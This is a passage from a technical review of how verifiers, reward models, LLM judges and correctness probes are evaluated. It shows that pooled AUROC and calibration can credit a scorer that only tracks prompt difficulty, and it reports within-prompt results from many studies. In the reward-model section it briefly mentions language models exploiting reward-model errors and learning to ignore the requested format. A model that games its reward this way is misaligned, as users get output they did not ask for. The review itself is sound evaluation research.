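where the three terms are the average quality of the verifier's choice, of a random choice, and of the best available answer. It is the share of the possible gain from best-of-N that the verifier obtains. Suppose a verifier picks a correct answer for 95 percent of the easy prompts and 40 percent of the hard ones. Its top-1 accuracy is 67.5 percent. A random choice gets 50 percent and a perfect one 100 percent, so the recovery rate is 17.5 / 50 = 35 percent. The difficulty-only scorer's is zero. Unanimous groups don't affect recovery when answers are simply right or wrong, because every way of choosing gets the same result on them, although they can raise or lower top-1 accuracy.

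Developers should measure recovery at the number of candidates (N) they plan to use. The 2021 GSM8K verifier got worse beyond about 400 candidates, so a good result at N = 4 may not hold at N = 1,000.

The accuracy of a larger system that contains the verifier is a poor substitute for these measures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a score-weighted vote among five answers. Four answers give the same wrong result and score 1 each, and the only correct answer scores 2. The scores rank the correct answer above every wrong one, but the wrong result wins the vote 4 to 2.

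Some verifiers return only "pass" or "fail". *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores them by calculating, for each prompt, the percentage of correct answers passed and the percentage of incorrect answers failed. It averages each percentage over prompts, adds the two averages, and subtracts 100. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Suppose a verifier passes every answer to the easy half of the prompts and fails every answer to the hard half. If 90 percent of the correct answers are to easy prompts and 90 percent of the incorrect answers are to hard ones, the verifier scores 80 when all the answers are pooled. When the percentages are averaged by prompt, both are 50 and the score is 0.

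### Why good calibration is not evidence of judgment

A verifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 70 percent of answers scored 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers. The difficulty-only scorer has an ECE of exactly zero, as would a scorer that gave 0.5 to every answer in the test set.

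Taubenfeld and colleagues make this argument with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05, and they also tested whether it matters in practice. They had nine open-weight models rate their own answers on four reasoning datasets, with no separately trained verifier, and used the ratings to weight a vote among ten answers. The table gives the averages for four ways of obtaining the rating. The saving is the reduction in the number of answers needed to match an unweighted vote.

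| Source of the rating | ECE after rescaling (lower is better) | Within-question discrimination | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the answer's own text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model puts on the token "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Calibration error would have been a poor guide to which of the four ratings to use for weighting votes, because the best-calibrated one was the least useful. Within-question discrimination ranked all four correctly by usefulness. Four methods are too few to show that calibration and judgment work against each other, and the most useful rating was also the second-best calibrated.

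*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes the part of a model's error that calibration doesn't measure. For losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the expected loss is the sum of a calibration loss, an irreducible loss from randomness in the outcome, and a *grouping loss*, which arises when a model gives the same score to cases whose true probabilities differ. In the paper's example, a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 60 percent to a group made up of one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where 20 percent do. The difficulty-only scorer similarly gives 0.9 to nine correct answers and one incorrect one. Its calibration loss is zero, and if a careful reader could settle whether each answer is correct, its irreducible loss is also zero, so its whole squared error of 0.09 is grouping loss.

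A scorer that gives every answer to a prompt the same score cannot have an average squared error (Brier score) below the average of $p(1-p)$ over the prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's pass rate in the test set and every prompt has the same number of answers. In the example, that limit is 0.09. A verifier with a lower Brier score must be distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. A verifier with a higher one may be doing so too, because it can rank answers well and still give badly calibrated scores.

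Recalibration changes the scale of the scores but keeps their order, apart from sometimes creating ties, so it doesn't supply the missing judgment. When Landesberg recalibrated five prompted judges this way, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23 percent on average, while recovery fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Controls for difficulty

Many test sets have only one answer per prompt, which rules out any within-prompt measure. The alternative is to compare the verifier with a *question-only baseline*, a model that predicts correctness from the prompt without seeing the answer. If the verifier's pooled AUROC is no higher than the baseline's, there is no evidence that reading the answer helped. Bulut required in advance that the confidence interval for the difference in AUROC, computed by resampling problems, exclude zero.

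A weak baseline makes the verifier look good. Bulut's baseline used the text of the problem and facts about it, and Bulut acknowledges that a probe on the model's activations before it starts to answer would have been stronger. The fairest baseline for a trained verifier is probably a copy of the same model, trained on the same data with the answers deleted. Even a clear win over that baseline doesn't prove that the verifier is judging the solution, because an answer's length and hesitations also reveal how hard the question was, and the verifier could be using them to estimate difficulty more accurately.

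Machine-translation researchers use a similar control to test their methods for evaluating metrics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, trained on human ratings, that receive only the source text or only a reference translation. These sentinels give every translation of a passage the same score, so a sound evaluation method should rank them low. A third sentinel receives only the translation. The equivalent for a verifier would be a model that receives the answer without the prompt, which would show how accurately a model can grade answers from style and length alone.

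Some scorers are designed to give one score per problem. One is EigenScore, which measures how much a model's sampled programs for a problem differ in the model's hidden states. Because it cannot rank those programs, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares it with other predictors at the level of whole problems.

Researchers can also *stratify* by difficulty, sorting prompts into bands by pass rate and computing AUROC within each band. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because pass rates can still vary within a band. If a band contains equal numbers of prompts with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.3, a scorer that only distinguishes the two groups still gets an AUROC of 0.66. Benchmarks and their subsets are coarser bands. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026)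 avoids pooled AUROC as a headline result because it rewards a score for being higher on the easier subsets. The paper adds that comparing two methods on the same pooled data cancels only part of this effect.

When each prompt has several rollouts, the *leave-one-out pass rate* shows how well a verifier could perform by judging difficulty alone. It scores each answer by the share of the other answers to the same prompt that are correct. This requires knowing which answers are correct, so the method is a baseline for comparison and not a usable verifier. Bulut obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.873 this way on public DeepSeek-R1 answers, even though most problems had only one other answer from which to calculate the rate.

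Within a prompt, the leave-one-out pass rate ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one, because leaving out a correct answer lowers the average of the rest and leaving out an incorrect one raises it. If $S$ of $k$ answers are correct, a correct answer gets $(S-1)/(k-1)$ and an incorrect one gets $S/(k-1)$. With nine correct answers out of ten, for example, each correct answer gets 8/9 and the incorrect one gets 9/9. The within-prompt AUROC is therefore always 0. This is an artefact of the arithmetic, and a verifier with no information about the answers should still be compared with 0.5.

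### The same error in predicting task difficulty

Researchers can make a similar mistake one level up, when the thing they want to predict is difficulty itself. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, study whether a model can tell how hard a task is before any agent attempts it. They collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, attempted by 497 agents, and fitted the formula

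$$P(\text{agent } a \text{ succeeds at task } t) = \sigma(\theta_a - \beta_t),$$

where $\theta_a$ is the agent's ability and $\beta_t$ the task's difficulty. Earlier work had graded difficulty predictors by putting the predicted difficulties into this formula and computing an AUC over all attempts. But a successful and an unsuccessful attempt often come from different agents, and the stronger agent's attempt tends to get the higher score whatever the predictor does.

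Krsteski and Meyer got an AUC of 0.715 when they gave every task the same difficulty, 0.806 when they gave each task its benchmark's average difficulty, and 0.937 when they used the fitted difficulties. Shuffling the fitted difficulties among tasks lowered the AUC to 0.610, worse than using one difficulty for every task, because wrong difficulties add noise to the information from the agents' abilities. The benchmark averages correspond to a difficulty-only verifier. They can be used to separate hard benchmarks from easy ones, but not to choose tasks within a benchmark.

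To remove differences between benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer standardised difficulty within each one and measured how well predictors ranked the tasks. Their best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted difficulties, or 0.23 on benchmarks it had not trained on. They also measured the share of task pairs within a benchmark that each predictor ordered correctly, giving no credit for ties. The constant and the benchmark averages scored 0, while the shuffled difficulties scored 0.5. With half credit for ties, all three would have scored 0.5, which better reflects that none of them can rank tasks within a benchmark.

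### What an evaluation should report

For judges that select answers, Landesberg's minimum is the overall correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery and top-1 accuracy. A fuller report on a learned verifier would give:

- the number of prompts, rollouts per prompt and mixed groups, and whether any test prompts also appeared in training
- pooled and within-prompt AUROC side by side, with the weights, the rule for ties, the share of tied pairs, and intervals from resampling whole prompts
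- the pooled AUROC of a question-only baseline trained on the same data
- top-1 accuracy and recovery at the intended N, next to the result of a random choice, if the verifier will select answers
- calibration error, if anyone will read the scores as probabilities

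## Preference reward models and judges

Training on right-or-wrong labels rewards a verifier for learning how hard each prompt is. Training a preference reward model doesn't, because the loss only compares two answers to the same prompt. But the loss also doesn't prevent the score from depending on the prompt, and in practice the scores of both preference reward models and prompted judges vary a great deal from one prompt to the next.

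### The prompt constant in pairwise training

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score a reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Now take any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + C(x) - r(x,y^-) - C(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

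The pairwise loss is the same whatever the value of $C(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Training pushes the preferred answer's score up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's score down, so the two effects cancel for any weight that responds only to the prompt. The value of $C(x)$ therefore depends on the model's starting weights and on whatever else the model learns.

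The constant has no effect on best-of-N, but it matters when a developer applies one cutoff to answers from many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept the top 30 percent of answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2, a later collection. HelpSteer2's answers may simply be better, but the scores alone can't show whether they are.

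The constant also causes trouble when developers combine several reward models, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. The aim of combining them is to make it harder for a language model to exploit the errors of any single reward model. One cautious rule is to take the lowest score that any model gives an answer. Suppose the first model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and the second scores them at 10 and 12. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so A wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores doesn't affect its training loss, but it changes the lowest scores to 0 and 1, so B wins.

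Averaging is safe for choosing between answers to one prompt, since the models' constants shift every answer's average by the same amount. In the example, B has the higher average both times. The median isn't safe, and neither is the mean minus the standard deviation, another cautious rule the researchers tried.

Eisenstein and colleagues put the scores of different reward models on a shared scale by adding a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, to the loss. Of all the equivalent reward models, the penalty favours the one whose two scores for each pair sum to zero. But it also pulls every prompt's average towards the same value, which makes it harder to tell from the scores when all the answers to a prompt are poor. They note that reward models trained on labels for individual answers don't have the problem of mismatched scales.

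### How the constant can become a preference for a format

A reward model may add a constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt. Because it reads the prompt and the answer as one text, it may attach that constant to something in the answer, which can change which answer scores higher. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Suppose every training answer to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, and every answer to a request for a brief is a brief. The model can score the academic papers much higher than the briefs without changing the loss, and the data don't show whether the extra points belong to the request or to the format.

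The difference appears when a language model in training answers a request for a brief with an academic paper on the right theme. If the extra points are for the format, this answer can outscore a proper brief. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write academic papers regardless of what the user asks for.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, so it ranked the article slightly higher. With the paper's correction, the article scored −5.76 and the advertisement −4.19.

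The correction adds a second output to the reward model, a linear layer that reads the model's state at the last token of the prompt and predicts the average score of the answers, $C$. Training adds a penalty that pulls both scores towards that prediction:

$$\eta\left[(r^+ - C)^2 + (r^- - C)^2\right] = \eta\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(r^+ - r^-)^2 + 2(\bar r - C)^2\right],$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores and $\bar r$ is their mean. During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts $C$ from each reward.

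In the advertising example, the change in ranking must come from the penalty, which alters what the reward model learns. The subtraction can't have caused it. The second output depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it lowers the scores of the article and the advertisement by the same amount. As the right-hand side shows, the penalty also discourages large gaps between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which works against the main loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints make the reward model less accurate.

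Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, was trained against several reward models. The table shows how the resulting language models did on tests of knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (DROP), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and conversation (MT-Bench).

| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | BIG-Bench Hard | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.8 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 36.6 | 3.09 |
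| Prompt correction | 43.8 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 38.5 | 2.98 |
| Length correction (ODIN) | 42.3 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 3.12 |
| Joint correction for prompt and length | 45.9 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 3.67 |

The prompt correction alone helped on two tests, made no difference on one and hurt slightly on two. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of chat answers from 89.7 to 74.0 percent and raised it on reasoning from 52.2 to 55.4 percent. The joint correction did better than the standard model on all five tests. None of the five directly measures whether a model writes in the format the user requested, so the evidence for the original problem is mostly the worked examples and the average scores for each format, which moved closer together under the correction.

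### Predicting a reward model's average from the prompt

Since the loss doesn't determine $C(x)$, a reward model's average score on a prompt could in principle be arbitrary. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is. They used 4,000 prompts, split equally among coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models answered each prompt 32 times, and three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored the answers. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the average score from an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that an off-the-shelf model produces to represent the prompt's meaning.

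The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in average scores that the linear model explained, on held-out prompts. Each range covers the five language models, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the overall mean.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
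| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The averages are far from arbitrary. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that training on many prompts with few answers each may push reward models towards one scale for all prompts. Refusals may also score low whatever the prompt. But within mathematics the predictions were poor for two of the three reward models, so there is little evidence that those two models' scores track the kind of difficulty that an embedding can capture.

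An average score combines the prompt constant with the real quality of the answers, and this experiment can't separate them. The researchers also used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the best expected score, allowing for cost, and this worked better than using the same model for every prompt. The constant cancels in that comparison too, because all the language models get the same prompt. The result therefore shows that the predictions capture real differences between language models, but it provides no information about the constant.

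Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the scores with human ratings. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores of their six reward models, but about zero percent of the variance in the human ratings. On HelpSteer, the share was 45 to 65 percent for 18 released scorers, three of them prompted judges, and 26 percent for the human ratings. Part of the gap on HelpSteer comes from noise in the human ratings, because only one person rated each answer. Without that noise, the human share could be 32 to 55 percent, depending on how reliable the raters were.

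They also ran two tests of where this variation comes from. In the first, they gave every prompt the same stock reply, a polite sentence promising to help. If a score were a prompt constant plus the quality of the answer, the stock reply should score higher on prompts where real answers score higher. The correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the six models, so for most of them the prompt alone explains little of the variation. In the second test, they kept the real answers and replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. Answers to the same original prompt still got similar scores, and differences between prompts still made up 44 to 59 percent of the variance on HelpSteer2. Much of the apparent prompt constant therefore comes from features that answers to the same prompt share, as Wang and colleagues suspected.

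### Training on absolute ratings

Some reward models learn from ratings of individual answers instead. If $r_j$ is the model's score for answer $j$ and $h_j$ is the human rating, the squared error over the $n$ answers to one prompt splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big[(r_j - \bar r) - (h_j - \bar h)\big]^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The first part measures errors in how the answers differ, and a prompt constant cancels out of it. The second measures the error in the prompt's average, so this training directly pushes the model to learn that average.

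Suppose people rate two answers to one prompt 4 and 3, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. A pairwise loss is the same whether a reward model's scores match those ratings or are 1 and 0 for both prompts. With the 1 and 0 scores, selecting the top two answers overall keeps the ones rated 4 and 1. Regression trains the model to predict the ratings themselves, and selecting by those scores would keep the answers rated 4 and 3.

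Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the two losses by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, five times with each loss on the same 6,667 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. They then tested the trained models on HelpSteer.

| | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance between prompts | 45% | 71% |
| Within-prompt accuracy on pairs | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Mean rating of the top 30% of answers | 3.22 | 3.04 |

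Choosing answers at random would give a mean rating of 2.83, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.73. The regression and Bradley-Terry models were about equally good at comparing answers to the same prompt, but regression was clearly better at choosing from the whole pool. The Bradley-Terry models' scores varied more between prompts, even though their loss did not encourage this, and much of that variation did not help selection. Some of the difference came from the training settings, which the researchers had tuned separately for each loss. With the regression model's settings, the Bradley-Terry share fell to 60 percent.

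A second experiment tested whether learning the prompt average makes a model worse at judging individual answers. It compared models trained on four rated answers to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, with and without the second part of the squared error. On new prompts, models trained with the full loss selected answers with a mean rating of 3.35, against 3.23 without the second part, but they judged 75.3 percent of within-prompt pairs correctly, against 76.1 percent. This small drop in accuracy may not be general, since in the experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs the full loss gave higher within-prompt accuracy, at 68.1 percent against 65.0 percent.

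*WildReward* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a reward model trained by ordinal regression, which predicts a position on an ordered scale. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it had a much higher pooled AUROC than models trained on preference pairs. However, a model can also raise its pooled AUROC by recognising which requests usually go well. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the same model to select the top 30 percent of HelpSteer answers, the selected answers had a mean rating of 3.24. This was within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six other reward models, three of which were trained on pairs.

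Pairwise training can also determine the constant if the two answers come from different prompts, since $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$ then stays in the loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tried this on two datasets with six base models, using another reward model in place of human annotators. Training on pairs from different prompts gave better results than using pairs from the same prompt. The test was best-of-N, which compares answers to the same prompt, so the improvement must have come from better judgment of the answers. Perhaps comparisons across prompts are more informative because the answers differ more in quality.

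A newer type, the *generative reward model*, writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one on preference pairs. For each pair, the model writes several critiques and scores for each answer, and earns a reward when the preferred answer's scores are higher. After training, it rates one answer at a time, and *IRPM* describes its scores as comparable across sets of candidates. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would not change how its answers compare, so if the scores are also comparable across prompts, that must come from the model's instructions or its earlier training.

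### Prompted judges

Prompted judges don't learn from a developer's preference pairs or labelled rollouts, so neither loss can explain their behaviour. But a pooled measure can make them look better than they are, too. Landesberg tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Llama models, three of them from the same 70-billion-parameter model. The judge rated each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the ratings with the dataset's reference scores.

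The overall correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6 percent of the time, little better than the 25 percent expected by chance. It recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain from best-of-4 selection.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores, so the judge's high percentage does not show that it was grading the prompts. The judge was weak at comparing answers to the same prompt, but the overall correlation hid this because most of the variance was between prompts. In a separate test on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30 percent of the variance in correctness was between problems, and the overall correlation (0.38) was closer to the correlation within problems (0.30).

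Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. It was misleading about how useful each judge was, but it still ranked them correctly by recovery.

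Ties explain part of the failure. In the main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and rated the two answers equally in 66.5 percent of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1 percent. Landesberg then had the judge compare the two answers side by side and choose the better one. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and best-of-2 recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In 3,662 of the pairs, the judge's separate ratings had tied although the reference scores differed. In the direct comparison, it chose one of the answers in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5 percent of the time, which suggests it could detect many differences that didn't show up in its separate ratings.

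But ties can't be the whole explanation, because the judge's preferences matched the reference scores on only 67.6 percent of the pairs it didn't tie. Direct comparison doesn't always help, either. In a small best-of-4 test, comparing every pair of answers lowered recovery from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8 percent came from separate ratings, which gave only 21.0 percent in the main test, so the small test must have been much easier in some way.

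The main test also differs from ordinary best-of-N, where all the candidates come from one model with one set of instructions. A pilot study of ordinary best-of-N found an overall correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. It covered only 24 prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

Newer judges still produce many ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate each HelpSteer answer ten times and averaged the ratings. Sonnet still tied on 36 percent of within-prompt pairs and Haiku on 27 percent, and each was right on about 75 percent of the rest. With half credit for ties, they scored 66 and 69 percent, about the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter regression model's 68 percent on the same dataset.

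## Correctness verifiers and probes in mathematics and question answering

Within-prompt AUROC varies widely across the several kinds of scorer that researchers have tested in mathematics and question answering. One probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.849 did no better than guessing within a prompt, while a trained reward model had a median within-prompt AUROC of 0.92. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much of the answer the scorer receives.

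### Predictions made without the answer

Published probes predict, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, whether a reasoning model's attempt will succeed. Bulut tested whether difficulty alone could produce AUROCs in this range by scoring each attempt with the leave-one-out pass rate, the fraction of other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. The table shows the results on three public collections of answers.

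| Answering model and task | Problems | Other attempts per problem | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics (192,315 answers) | 91,573 | usually 1 | 0.873 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond (16,384 answers) | 64 | 255 | 0.917 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH (1,024 answers scored) | 128 | 255 | 0.981 |

GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so the high figures aren't limited to mathematics. The DeepSeek-R1 figure is probably the lowest because one other attempt gives only a rough idea of a problem's difficulty.

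Difficulty alone can therefore match or beat the published probes on pooled AUROC. This doesn't prove that those probes rely on difficulty, since a probe has no access to the results of other attempts. But Bulut found that none of the papers compared a probe on the model's reasoning with a question-only baseline, so their figures can't rule it out.

Seo and colleagues measured how well the wording of a question predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. They gave only the question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. An encoder that small stores few facts, and it had no access to Llama's internal states, but the classifier still reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

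They then compared it with a probe on Llama's own hidden states, and with Llama's confidence in the first token of its answer when it was told to reply in one word. They built harder versions of the datasets, in which the test questions cover different subjects from the training questions. For Mintaka, they also removed questions with only two possible answers.

| Dataset | Question-only encoder | Probe on hidden states | One-word confidence |
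|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, harder version | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, harder version | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, harder version | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

On ParaRel, the probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing when tested on new subjects, and a single confidence score did better. The probe had evidently learned which subjects Llama was good at. On Explain, which asks for long answers, the probe also did much worse on new subjects but still beat the confidence score.

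Seo and colleagues treat the gap between the probe and the encoder as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On the original ParaRel, that gap is only about 0.06. But all three scorers make their predictions before the model has written its answer, so they can only score difficulty. The gap therefore separates what is hard for models in general from what is hard for Llama in particular.

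The choice of test questions can make recognising difficulty even more useful to a detector. Sharma and colleagues trained their detectors only on questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries, but their test set also included every question it had never answered correctly. Those questions don't affect within-question AUROC, but they add many cross-question pairs to the pooled AUROC, and a detector can get those pairs right by recognising questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly. Because of this kind of problem, they report both measures.

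### The first few tokens

In 2025, Joey David reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe on the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The test had one attempt per problem, so it contained no within-prompt pairs. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a public collection of 256 answers to each of 128 MATH problems. The answers came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Bulut ran the stored answers through a compressed copy of the model to recover approximate hidden states, trained probes on those states, and tested the probes on problems not used to train them.

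| Tokens into the answer | Pooled AUROC | Within-prompt AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-prompt figures come from the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers, and they are indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions Bulut tested. Those problems had 5,632 answers in total, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. At four tokens, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting by pairs instead of failures gives 0.515, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562, so a strong average effect is unlikely under either weighting.

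The pooled figure could be so high because the wrong answers were concentrated in a few problems. About 7 percent of all answers were wrong, and 94 percent of those were to those 22 problems. A probe that recognised these problems would rank most of the wrong answers low without any information about the answers themselves.

A probe trained on pooled answers may also miss a signal, so Bulut tried two other kinds. One kind, trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, never scored above 0.556 within a prompt. The other was a separate probe for each problem, tested on that problem's remaining answers. At four tokens these probes averaged 0.476, but on three of the 22 problems they scored between 0.78 and 0.92. Two of those three were the problems on which the model sometimes failed by answering without reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.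 The first tokens can therefore reveal some failures, but not the common ones on hard problems.

A second, less conclusive experiment by Bulut started with a baseline that used the problem and the identity of the model, then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty and how quickly its hidden states changed. On held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the experiment showed no clear benefit but could have missed a moderate one.

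Kirin's probe, which reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning about a logic puzzle, is evidence that a probe can grade solution quality and not just task difficulty. The puzzles were answered by Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. In 73 held-out pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74 percent of the time, with an interval from 64 to 83 percent. A baseline that combined facts about the puzzle with the model's confidence did so 52 percent of the time. In a larger check with 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 71 percent of the time.

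The probe may have been detecting something other than the quality of the reasoning, though. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs, the model reached its conclusion later in the correct answer than in the incorrect one. The probe was right in 76 percent of those pairs and only 52 percent of the others, so it was mostly detecting attempts in which the model would soon reach a wrong conclusion. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens did about as well, with 75 percent accuracy on the held-out pairs.

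The effect may also be narrow. On GSM8K, the same kind of probe was right in 53 percent of 253 pairs, with an interval from 45 to 61 percent. On an earlier version of the Ouro model, it was right in 57 percent of 102 logic pairs, with an interval from 46 to 67 percent. Both intervals include chance. Kirin's result and two of Bulut's three exceptions point to the same kind of early signal, that the model is about to answer too soon.

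### Certainty over the whole answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and many methods treat concentrated probabilities as a sign that an answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of this concentration in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, using five reasoning models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition). One measure, the *logit gap*, is the difference in raw score between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the answer.

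The four measures separated correct from incorrect answers better across different questions than within the same question in all 60 combinations of measure, model and benchmark. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them. For the logit gap, the average AUROC was 0.801 across questions and 0.583 within them. The pooled AUROC of 0.799 was almost the same as the across-question figure because about 99 percent of the correct-incorrect pairs came from different questions.

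This certainty is not a trained verifier, a probe or a prompted judge. Nobody fitted it to correctness labels, so training on pooled answers can't explain why it tracks difficulty. The more likely reason is that a model tends to be less certain throughout its answer when the question is hard for it. A verifier that learned to use signs of uncertainty in an answer could pick up difficulty in the same way.

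How well certainty worked within a question depended on the model and the measure. With every mixed question weighted equally, the logit gap's within-question AUROC was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. Its average over all models and benchmarks was 0.615, compared with 0.528 for the log-probability of the most likely token.

Part of the contrast arises because the two tests include different questions. Very easy and very hard questions are the simplest to tell apart, but many of them drop out of the within-question test, which can only use mixed questions, those with both correct and incorrect answers. When Zhou and colleagues used the same mixed questions for both tests, the logit gap's C-index, which measures how well the scores rank questions by pass rate, fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and the interval for its lead over the within-question AUROC included zero. The lead was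 still clear for two of the other three measures. The same caution applies to any study that compares a pooled AUROC from all its prompts with a within-prompt AUROC from the mixed ones.

### Finished answers and trained reward models

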